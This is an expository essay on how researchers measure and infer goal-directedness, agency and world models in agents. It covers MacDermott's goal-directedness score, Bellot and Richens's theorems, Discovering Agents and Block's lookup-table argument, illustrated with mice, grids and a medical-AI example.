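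In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each half of the time. The mouse goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average log probability it gives the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

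The score depends heavily on the environment. A mouse that behaves like A and always goes right scores the full 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. If the cheese is on the left half the time, the mouse scores 0, because knowing where the cheese is no longer helps to predict where the mouse goes. The CoinRun agents were trained in the first situation, with the coin always at the right-hand end. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, for example when a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment.

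A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The measure counts consistent failure as much as consistent success, on the grounds that neither is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.

The score depends just as heavily on which goals the observer considers. The researchers tested this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where a wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. Policies that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 with respect to the environment's own reward, but 26.1 with respect to the goal that fitted them best. In another experiment, widening the target from one square to three lowered the best policy's score for the environment's own reward from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easier target is less informative. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed above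 30, since the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so appeared to be pursuing only those.

A deterministic system gets the highest possible score if the observer defines its goal in terms of its own actions, because the observer can always say that its goal was to do exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. Leaving out what the system's goal is actually about makes the score misleadingly low. They recommend treating the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

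The paper also proves that if a mouse's movements affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will always appear at least as goal-directed towards the cheese as towards ending its hunger. The measure therefore can't show whether the mouse wants cheese for its own sake. It can't detect planning either, because a mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex gets the same score, 0.69, as one that thinks ahead.

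### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard direct much of their criticism at this measure. In one of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random wandering works as well as any other behaviour. Under MacDermott and colleagues' rules, a system can't be goal-directed towards something it doesn't affect, so the score should be zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether it is zero depends on how the observer models the situation and what counts as affecting the outcome.

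Their case with two mice is harder to analyse. Both mice smell the cheese and see each other move. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To calculate the best move for either mouse, the observer has to assume that they are competing or cooperating, then work out what each expects of the other. This calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes a single agent whose environment doesn't reason about it.

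Because of these difficulties, Rajcic and Søgaard return to Dennett. On his account, several attributions of goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A researcher who accepts this account can't also claim to have measured a property that the system has by itself.

That conclusion correctly describes the number, but it allows more objectivity than their paper's title suggests. Once the observer has stated the goals, the environment and the weights, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard say they don't consider the measures "fundamentally misguided", and mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the methods only where those assumptions hold.

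Two descriptions that predict a device equally well can stop doing so when the device is changed. Levine describes rewiring a thermostat so that it controls an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. Before the rewiring, "keep the room close to the setting" predicted the thermostat's behaviour as well as the mechanical rule did. Afterwards, only the mechanical rule works, unless the observer adds that the thermostat falsely believes it still controls a heater.

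*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* offers a reply to that last escape. It cites Rajcic and Søgaard's objections and responds by judging an agent's actions against the agent's own picture of its surroundings, which it tries to read from the agent's internal activity. This would work well for C, because C's code contains an empty map that justifies the odds of 53 to 1, while B's code contains no map that could justify them.

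Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to mean that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no common trace. But the experiment covers only raw weights, and networks with very different weights may still carry similar information in their activity while they work.

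### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that agency itself exists only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices made by the observer. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that each depends on one of the observer's choices.

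An agent needs a boundary, but an observer could draw the boundary of a person holding a stick with or without the stick. An agent must also be the source of its actions, but which part of a system qualifies can depend on the variables the observer uses to describe causes. It needs a goal, but even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal. Finally, it must adapt its actions to what it senses. A fixed rule that gives different actions for different inputs meets this requirement if any change of action counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

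Whether C is a planner can depend on where the observer draws the boundary. With its map and counts inside the boundary, C is a planner. But suppose somebody had painted the counts on the floor, and the observer drew the boundary around only C's last instruction, which is to move to the neighbouring square with the lowest count. The boundary would then contain only a reactive rule that responds to the painted numbers, and the planning would be part of the environment.

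*Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a related view through a different argument. It treats agency as a way of describing events that leaves out some of a system's physical links to the rest of the world. For example, a gas may be compressed because a person pushed a piston or because the wind pushed a mass of air downhill. The person or the wind can be called "the agent" if the description leaves out what caused the push.

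Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and they have not yet defined a frame mathematically or given a proof. The argument's weak point is inferring that the choice of frame is arbitrary because several choices are plausible. Speed is also relative to a frame, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another and agree on the result. No such conversion rules exist yet for agency. Abel and colleagues do suggest preferring frames that predict or explain more. If that works, it will favour a frame in which a rock simply rolls downhill over one in which it wants to.

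A different reply comes from the account they build on. According to *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023), Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to "define its own individuality". A living cell arguably does this by building and repairing its own membrane, so an observer who drew the boundary elsewhere would miss something about the cell. The reply doesn't help with a program like C, which does nothing to mark itself off from the grid.

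Other researchers look for a condition inside the system that wouldn't depend on an observer's interpretation. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with having beliefs, updating them and acting on them for a goal, instead of comparing how well different stances predict the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) requires a system to transform the information it receives irreversibly and to be able to change how it does so over time. C plans, but it would probably fail the second requirement because its code always treats the same input the same way. A system that met both requirements might still not plan.

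## What designed tests can prove about an agent's world model

Researchers can go beyond scoring a single trajectory by stating their assumptions exactly and proving what follows from them. A group at Google DeepMind published two such proofs in 2025. One shows that an observer may know everything about how a system behaves in one environment and still fail to predict its choice after a single change. The other shows that an experimenter who can set a system enough goals can reconstruct a world model from its choices. The results don't conflict, because they assume different things about what the observer can do.

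### Two models that agree until blood pressure changes

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y. Their assumptions favour the observer. The AI always chooses the treatment that its world model predicts will work better on average, and that model is correct about both treatments in the population the AI learned from. The observer knows all this and has unlimited data on the results of both treatments.

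Now suppose some patients also take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. Nobody has seen the AI treat such patients, and the observer wants to know which treatment it will choose.

In the example, patients come in five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. Only types 1 and 4 normally have high blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work for each type under two possible world models, first in normal conditions and then with blood pressure held high.

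| Patient type | Normal blood pressure | Works normally | Held high, model 1 | Held high, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | low | Y | neither | X |
| 3 | low | X | Y | X |
| 4 | high | both | both | both |
| 5 | low | neither | Y | X |
| Success of X | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success of Y | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions in normal conditions, so an AI with either one chooses Y. If blood pressure is held high, an AI with model 1 still chooses Y, while an AI with model 2 switches to X. The observer could not tell which model the AI has from any amount of data from the original population.

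The observer can still work out how far apart the possible models are. Bellot and colleagues call the difference between the expected results of two choices the preference gap. Here it is the success rate of Y minus that of X, with blood pressure held high. Every model that fits the data gives the same results for types 1 and 4, because their blood pressure is high anyway. Type 4 does well on both treatments and type 1 only on Y, so together they add 0.2 to the gap. Types 2, 3 and 5 make up the other 60% of patients, and nobody has seen them with high blood pressure. The gap is lowest, at 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, if all three do well only on X, and highest, at 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, if all three do well only on Y.

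Bellot and colleagues give minimums of −0.4 for the AI's preference for Y over X and −0.8 for its preference for X over Y. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the minimum preference for the other were above zero. Both minimums are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either. The data still help a little, since both minimums would be −1 without them.

For this example, their general condition reduces to

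lowest gap in favour of Y = P(high, success | Y) − P(high, success | X) − P(low)

which is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The observer can rule out X only if Y's advantage among patients who already have high blood pressure is larger than the whole share of patients who don't. If 80% of patients normally had high blood pressure and Y's advantage among them came to 0.4 of the population, the lowest gap would be 0.2 and the AI would certainly choose Y. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever the condition fails for a pair of treatments, there are two models that fit the data and rank those treatments in opposite orders.

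### The causal hierarchy

The example is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem, which builds on Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels: what tends to occur together, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. According to the theorem, data from one level are generally not enough to answer questions from a higher one. In the medical example, the data include the results of giving each treatment to all kinds of patients, so they show what changing the treatment would do. But nobody set the patients' blood pressure, so the data show only which results accompany high blood pressure, not what raising it would do.

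Wider experience helps if it includes the right interventions. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits tighten when the AI has also learned correctly from environments in which somebody fixed some of the variables. If it had learned from patients whose blood pressure the second drug kept high, we could directly infer its choice for such patients.

An unexplained change gives weaker guarantees than the drug does. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the earlier data show. In another version of the example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure, up from 40%, and nobody knows why. For patients with high blood pressure, the guaranteed minimums are −0.55 and −1, lower than with the drug. The cause of the older patients' high blood pressure may also affect how well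 the treatments work, whereas the drug changes only blood pressure.

These limits assume that the AI has accurate beliefs and a known goal, and weaker assumptions widen them. If the model's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, the minimums fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI instead pursues its own measure of health, and that measure shows health at least 90% of the time when the doctors' measure does, the minimums are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both minimums fall to −1. The relationship matters because goals that coincide in training can differ afterwards, as getting the coin and going right did in CoinRun.

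At the highest level of the hierarchy, behaviour reveals even less. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the AI considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, whatever the AI does, the difference it believes group membership makes could lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that includes zero. So no behaviour could show that the AI considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them even nearly fair.

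All of this concerns a system that the observer already knows uses a world model to choose its actions. Knowing that a system plans may therefore not be enough to predict what it will do.

### Reading a world model from either-or choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the experimenter more freedom. It proves that if a system is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain accurate information about what its actions do. Such a system can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991. He held that the world is its own best model, so a system could behave intelligently by reacting to what it meets, without any internal representation of the world. D deals with walls in this way.

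The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the state it is in, receives a goal and returns an action. A goal can have several parts that the agent must complete in order, and the number of parts is the goal's depth. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

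To see how the method works, imagine that Kind's grid is slippery. On one particular square, moving right succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the agent slips and stays where it is. The experimenter wants to find p by looking only at the agent's choices, so they give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- go up first, then try the slippery move 25 times and succeed at most k times;
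- go down first, then try the slippery move 25 times and succeed more than k times.

After each attempt, the agent must return to the slippery square, but it can take as long as it likes. Its first move commits it to one of the two options, so a competent agent picks the more likely one. The experimenter repeats the question, raising k from 0 to 25, and notes the value of k at which the agent switches from going down to going up.

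Suppose p is 0.5. The chance of at most 9 successes is 11%, so the agent goes down. The chance of at most 15 successes is 89%, so it goes up. At k = 12, both options have exactly a 50% chance. A perfect agent therefore first goes up at k = 12 or 13, and dividing that k by 25 gives an estimate for p of 0.48 or 0.52.

The theorem guarantees an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the depth of the goal. Each attempt adds two parts, getting to the square to try the move and then getting the required result, and the first move adds one more. So 25 attempts make a depth of 51. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0, the guaranteed error is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. In this example the actual error is only 0.02, because the formula has to cover every case.

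An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse option as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 11, the chances are 34.5% and 65.5%, so either choice is acceptable. At k = 10, they are 21% and 79%, so the agent has to go down. By the same reasoning, it has to go up by k = 14. The agent therefore switches between k = 11 and k = 14, which gives an estimate of p between 0.44 and 0.56. The guaranteed bound on the error rises to 0.14, but the estimate is still quite good for a fairly poor agent.

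The method works less well for rare events. If p is 0.01, an agent asked about 25 attempts picks "at most 0 successes" straight away, because that outcome has a 78% chance. The experimenter then estimates p as 0, the same estimate they would get if the move never worked. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited range of goals, need not have learned such unlikely transitions.

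One experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of the greatest depth tested, the models recovered from agents that had learned from 500 random steps had an average error of 0.155, compared with 0.031 for agents that had learned from 10,000 steps. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents improved. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works on systems that do not plan, because all these agents planned with a learned model, though the method had no access to it.

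### Why short-sighted agents reveal nothing

If every goal has only one part, the formula divides by zero and gives no guarantee. To determine whether their method was too weak or there was nothing to find, Richens and colleagues studied agents whose goals all concern the state immediately after the next action. They proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about any transition probability.

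Suppose an agent has to be on a certain square after its next move, and it chooses right. The experimenter learns only that no other move has a better chance of getting it there. Moving right might work 90% of the time and the other moves 10%, or moving right might work once in a thousand attempts and the others never, or all four moves might be equally good. Testing other squares, or groups of squares, produces more rankings of the same kind. All these rankings are consistent with every move having the same chances, so they set no limit on the size of any chance.

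Longer goals reveal how large a probability is because they involve repeated attempts, so the experimenter can express the probability as a count and compare it with k. Theorists who fit beliefs and goals to an agent's choices often consider only single decisions, which don't provide such a count.

The result doesn't rule out world models in short-sighted agents. An agent might compute all the transition probabilities correctly and use them only to choose its next move. It would make the same choices as an agent that had stored only the rankings, so an experimenter would have to look inside the agents to tell them apart.

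### Agents that can't see and choose at random

The 2025 theorem applies to agents that see the whole state of the environment and never act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

Randomness in the agent's choices makes the estimate less precise. An agent that chose its first move by tossing a coin would achieve at least half of the best possible success on every either-or goal, whatever the value of p. The new proof therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. For the slippery square, with p = 0.5, no failures and 25 attempts, Cifuentes's formula gives a maximum error of 0.18 instead of 0.1.

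More surprisingly, the theorem still holds when the agent can't see where it is. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, the experimenter can recover the transition probabilities from its choices, because the either-or goals don't require skilful movement. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the slippery square and try the move again, and since the goal has no time limit, wandering works as well as any other way of getting there. The agent only needs to know enough to choose its first move, and it may even achieve the goal without knowing that it has.

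Cifuentes admits that this is odd and suggests two changes that might avoid it. The first is to state the goals in terms of what the agent observes. Then, if every state looked the same, the best choices would not depend on the transition probabilities, and nobody could recover those probabilities. The second is to penalise the agent for taking a long time, which might make the theorem false.

Cifuentes also found simpler questions. The experimenter can ask the agent to choose between one success and a run of s failures, instead of asking about every way to get at most k successes in 25 attempts. If p is 0.2, the chance of seven failures in a row is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, so a perfect agent chooses the failures. The chance of eight is about 0.17, so it chooses the success. From these two answers, the experimenter can conclude that p is between about 0.19 and 0.20. This version of the theorem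 requires competence at far fewer goals, so it applies to less capable systems too.

### A world model in the policy, but no planning

These theorems prove that a competent enough system's policy contains a world model. As Richens and colleagues say explicitly, they don't prove that the system uses the model for anything in particular, such as planning.

"Contains" here means that someone with the right method could extract the information. The proof can't show more than that, because the method receives only the policy. It therefore extracts the same world model from any two systems with the same policy, whether or not they plan.

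An agent's answers can reveal transition probabilities even if the agent never predicts the result of a move. Suppose a model-free learner practises the either-or questions about the slippery square. For each value of k, it tries going up and going down many times and keeps whichever has led to success more often. After the first move it wanders at random, which works as well as anything else. At k = 9, going down succeeds 89% of the time and going up 11%, so it soon settles on going down. Once it has done the same for every k, the experimenter can recover p from its answers, just as with a planner. With enough practice on other squares and moves, its answers would reveal the whole table of transition probabilities. The learner itself has only 26 habits for each transition, and the experimenter calculates the probability from them.

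A defender of the inference to planning could reply that this learner has practised only the questions used in the proof. A system that handled every goal up to depth 51 would be far more impressive, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no learner could practise them all. If it succeeded at goals it had never met, planning would be a reasonable explanation. But this argument depends on what can be learned and stored in practice, so it needs evidence about the system's training. Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small set of goals, which makes the theorem stronger but also makes it easier for systems like the habit learner to meet its conditions.

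Their theorem improves on one from 1970, in which Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem shows only, under several strong assumptions, that the regulator always does the same thing in the same state. A rule that gives the same action in every state would qualify, so even A could count as a model of the grid. The new theorem requires a model to contain enough information to predict what happens next, which A doesn't have.

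None of Kind's agents can take the new test, since they receive only the position of the food and can't be given an either-or goal. If somebody extended C to accept such goals, the experimenter could ask it to choose either to push right at (2,3) and get through, or to push right there and stay put. If a wall blocked the way, C would choose to stay put if the wall was on its map, but if its map was empty, it would choose to get through and fail. Richens and colleagues mention a variant of their theorem that fits this case. It assumes that an agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, and it recovers that model whether or not it is accurate.

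The medical AI shows another gap in what the method recovers. Model 1 and model 2 agree on its transition probabilities, which give the chance of each combination of blood pressure and success under each treatment. An experimenter could therefore recover these probabilities perfectly and still not know which treatment the AI would choose once the second drug had raised blood pressure. Richens and colleagues make the general point that an agent can handle new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but may need to know this to handle changes to the environment. The gap would close if giving the second drug were one of the agent's own actions, because the drug's effects would then be among the transition probabilities.

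### Finding the goal by choosing the environment

In these theorems, the experimenter sets the goal and recovers the world model. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem, in which an observer who knows the environment tries to work out the goal from behaviour. Behaviour in a single environment isn't enough to determine the goal fully. If a mouse can reach cheese, water or an empty corner equally easily and goes to the cheese, the observer learns that it prefers cheese, but not how much it values water.

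Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can choose the agent's environments. According to Richens and colleagues' summary of the result, the observer must know the best policy in several environments to fully determine the reward.

A series of mazes shows why choosing the environment helps. Suppose cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, an empty corner 0, and water an unknown amount v between 0 and 1. In each maze, the left path always leads to water. The right path leads to cheese with a probability q chosen by the observer, and otherwise to an empty corner. A mouse that maximises its average reward goes right when q is greater than v. By starting with q = 0.5 and halving the remaining range each time, the observer can find v to within 0.01 in seven mazes. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling all three values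 would not change the mouse's choices.

This works only under strong assumptions. The mouse has to choose the best path every time and value water equally in every maze. It also has to know q. Suppose water is worth 0.3, but the mouse believes the right-hand path leads to cheese only half as often as it does. It then goes right only when q is above 0.6, and the observer concludes that water is worth 0.6. A mouse that knew q and valued water at 0.6 would behave the same way in all seven mazes.

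An observer can work out an agent's goal from its choices if they know what it believes about the environment, or work out its beliefs if they know its goal. To infer both from the same choices, they need further assumptions, because any deterministic behaviour is ideal under some combination of goal and belief, a problem that McGregor and colleagues identified.

### Agents that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), use designed changes to decide whether a system is an agent at all. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with a man called Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because water makes the grass green. If somebody replaced the grass with a kind that needed less water, he would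 probably water it less, because the effect of watering is part of his reason for doing it.

This definition ties agency to pursuing a goal, whether or not the system plans. The observer doesn't have to guess the goal in advance, because the changes to which a system adapts are evidence of what it is trying to achieve. Given suitable variables and experiments, causal discovery algorithms can detect this adaptation automatically.

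The definition is harder to apply to Kind's agents. Suppose the experimenter swaps the "left" and "right" controls in the open grid, so that "right" moves an agent left. The food is at (5,3) and the agents start at (1,3). A and B return "right", move to (0,3) and push against the edge for ever. So does C, because its world model still contains the old controls. If the experimenter corrects C's model, C returns "left" and reaches the food in 4 steps.

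Another agent, F, adapts without planning. It remembers its last move and its last distance from the food, but it doesn't predict anything. If the last move brought it closer to the food, F repeats it. Otherwise, F tries the next direction in the order right, left, up, down. After the swap, F returns "right", moves further from the food, switches to "left" and reaches the food in 6 steps.

The conclusion changes if the swap happens before anyone builds the agents. Anyone who wanted B to reach the food would exchange "right" and "left" in its code. They could fix A just as easily by making it always return "left".

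| System | Controls swapped during a run | Controls swapped before the agent is built |
|---|---|---|
| A | ends at (0,3) | arrives in 4 steps |
| B | ends at (0,3) | arrives in 4 steps |
| C, not told of the swap | ends at (0,3) | arrives in 4 steps |
| C, told of the swap | arrives in 4 steps | arrives in 4 steps |
| F | arrives in 6 steps | arrives in 6 steps |

If adaptation has to happen during the task, F is an agent and the finished B isn't, while C's status depends on whether anyone tells it about the swap. If adaptation can happen during the system's design, all of them qualify, including A. But in A's case the programmer does the adapting, so it would make more sense to call the programmer and the program together an agent.

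MacDermott and colleagues distinguish pre-policy interventions, to which a system can adapt its policy, from post-policy interventions, which come too late for it to do so. They also treat adaptation as a matter of degree that can occur over very different periods. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They borrow Dennett's names for creatures that adapt by evolution (Darwinian), by experience (Skinnerian), by planning (Popperian) and by learning from others (Gregorian). These distinctions are more useful than a single verdict, as long as the observer specifies which system adapted and over what period.

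Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A medical AI that passed such a test for blood pressure would have learned the causal facts on which model 1 and model 2 differ. F's success after one swap does not show that it has a causal model, because one change is too few.

Whether a trained network meets Kenton and colleagues' definition can depend on whether retraining counts as adapting. The finished CoinRun agents didn't adapt when the coin was moved, but moving the coin a few times during training made the resulting agents much more likely to go for it. The network together with its training process therefore meets the definition with respect to the coin, but the finished network alone doesn't.

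## A lookup table that behaves like a planner

An agent that only looked up the stored moves of C, the planner on the grid, would behave exactly like C but would not plan. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument of this kind, using conversation instead of movement.

### Block's conversation machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it would behave intelligently in any situation. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others. The view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

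Judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If somebody typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program chose one of its stock replies about fathers. People found it convincing in short conversations, though it plainly had no thoughts. Block therefore leaves out the judge and lets his opponents assume that they can define a "sensible" reply. He also lets them count what a system can do as well as what it tends to do, because a paralysed or uncooperative person can still be intelligent. Their view is then that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

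This version avoids the usual objections to behaviourism, such as the point that an actor can pretend to be in pain. It is hard to see how something without intelligence could keep up a pretence of intelligence in every possible conversation, but Block's machine is meant to be an example of something that could.

A person can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. The questioner answers, and the machine finds the conversations that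 begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to everything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Because Jones only copies moves, his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant.

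Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a position he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible situations even though only one is intelligent.

Some philosophers reject this as chauvinism, because it seems to deny intelligence to anything that works differently from a human. Block replies by imagining that humans trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish their articles before psychologists discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. The two kinds of mind differ as two machines would if one reasoned directly in English and the other first translated each sentence into a logical notation. Block agrees that it would be absurd to conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent. Psychologism allows intelligent beings to use different kinds of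 process, and requires only that at least one kind, such as the lookup-table machine's, can't produce intelligent behaviour.

Block admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. Planning is easier to deal with because it is by definition a process, so a system that only looks up answers isn't planning, however one defines intelligence. Whether such a system could completely match a planner's behaviour remains an open question.

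### The same machine on the grid

On Kind's 7 × 7 grid, it could. The agent can be on any of 49 squares and the food on any of the other 48. Each of the remaining 47 squares either has a wall or doesn't, which gives 2⁴⁷ layouts. The table therefore needs

49 × 48 × 2⁴⁷ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁷ rows

with one of C's moves in each. Where walls cut the agent off from the food, the row holds whatever move C's code returns in that case. The code that reads the table is very short:

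```
row = number of the present situation
return table[row]
```

The table covers every layout of walls and food on this grid, so when an experimenter moves the food or adds a wall, the agent looks up a different row and finds the move that C would compute. It therefore passes every test from the earlier sections that uses only walls and food on this grid, including the dead ends, the traps and the new shortcuts, and it would pass any new test of that kind.

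The two agents do differ in size. Each row of the table stores one of four moves, which takes two bits, so the whole table needs about 83 petabytes, or more than 4,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. C needs a few lines of code and enough memory for 49 counts.

The two agents also take different amounts of time to choose a move. C's search takes longer when it can reach many squares from the food than when walls enclose the food in a small pocket, while the table agent reads one row either way. An experimenter with a good enough clock could measure this from outside. But the table's builder could store a delay with each move to imitate C's timing, or C's programmer could make it wait so that every move took equally long. So timing can distinguish these two agents, but not every planner from every table.

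On a larger grid, C can run the same search over more squares, but the table has no rows for the new situations. A bigger table could include them, but it would soon become impractically large as the grid grew.

| Grid | Rows | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9,216 | 2.3 kilobytes |
| 5 × 5 | 5 billion | 1.3 gigabytes |
| 7 × 7 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 83 petabytes |
| 8 × 8 | 1.9 × 10²² | 4.6 million petabytes |
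| 16 × 16 | 1.9 × 10⁸¹ | more bytes than there are atoms in the observable universe, on the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ |

On the smallest grid, the table is only slightly larger than a working version of C's program, so size would be poor evidence there. The table would be hard but possible to build for the 7 × 7 grid, and impossible to build for the 16 × 16 grid.

A change in the rules would also distinguish the two agents. If the agents could move diagonally, a programmer could correct C by changing the line that defines a square's neighbours, but would have to work out every row of the table again.

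### Is the machine's behaviour at fault?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal process. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism.

One objection is that the machine can't discuss news that broke after the programmers finished their list. Block replies that a modern Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, and would still be intelligent. But Crusoe could answer a question about a clap of thunder he heard during the conversation, whereas the machine receives only typed sentences. To meet such objections, Block extends the machine to a robot. If the robot's senses register only finitely many signals, as a digital camera does, only finitely many sequences of signals are possible in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a sensible action for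 each sequence, including those that contain the sound of thunder.

The objection is even weaker on the grid. The table agent receives the same inputs as C and always makes the same move as C, so any fault in its behaviour is also a fault in C's.

### A table too large to exist

Block's machine faces a more obvious objection, which is that nobody could ever build it. He takes up an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

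(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers write just one reply to each possible remark. If half of the 100 sentences are the questioner's, this version still has to cover about 10⁷⁵⁰ series of remarks. The list has to grow with the length of the conversation because a sensible reply can depend on everything said so far. The grid table, however, works unchanged for a run of any length because C's move depends only on the present situation.

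Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents claim that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a claim about what a concept means. He adds that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case a tape of any length could fit inside a head. This second reply is far-fetched, but his argument doesn't need it.

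If a real system finds good routes on a 16 × 16 grid for any layout the experimenter can think of, the experimenter can safely conclude that it isn't reading from a complete table. But it may still not be a planner. Block suggests that a mixed machine, with a fairly small number of stored conversations and some tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who also get bored and lose track of the conversation. On the grid, a mixed agent could follow B's rule and store exceptions for the layouts it was most likely to meet. In practice, such an agent is a much more serious alternative explanation to planning than a complete table is.

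Dennett proposed saving the behavioural definition by adding a condition that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. Block points out that this concedes his argument, because the condition is about the internal process. He also objects that human thought may only postpone such an explosion long enough to be useful, rather than avoid it.

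He then describes a second machine to which the amendment may not apply. It predicts what a person will do by computing the path of every particle in the person's body, so running it for longer just means solving the same equations again. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, but admits he hasn't fully argued the point. It is a less convincing example of planning without a planner than the table, because a computer that simulated every circuit of another computer running C would still go through C's search, one simulated circuit at a time.

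### Who did the planning?

Arguably, the table agent does involve planning, which took place earlier, when C filled in the rows. Block accepts the corresponding point about his machine, crediting its intelligence to its programmers. He distinguishes the machine from a two-way radio, which also passes on somebody else's intelligence. The person at the other end of the radio hears each question and thinks of an answer, whereas the programmers never hear the questioner.

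In a footnote, Block argues that where the list came from doesn't matter. If a cosmic accident had produced the same machine, nobody would have thought up its replies, but it would be just as unintelligent because its processing would be just as simple.

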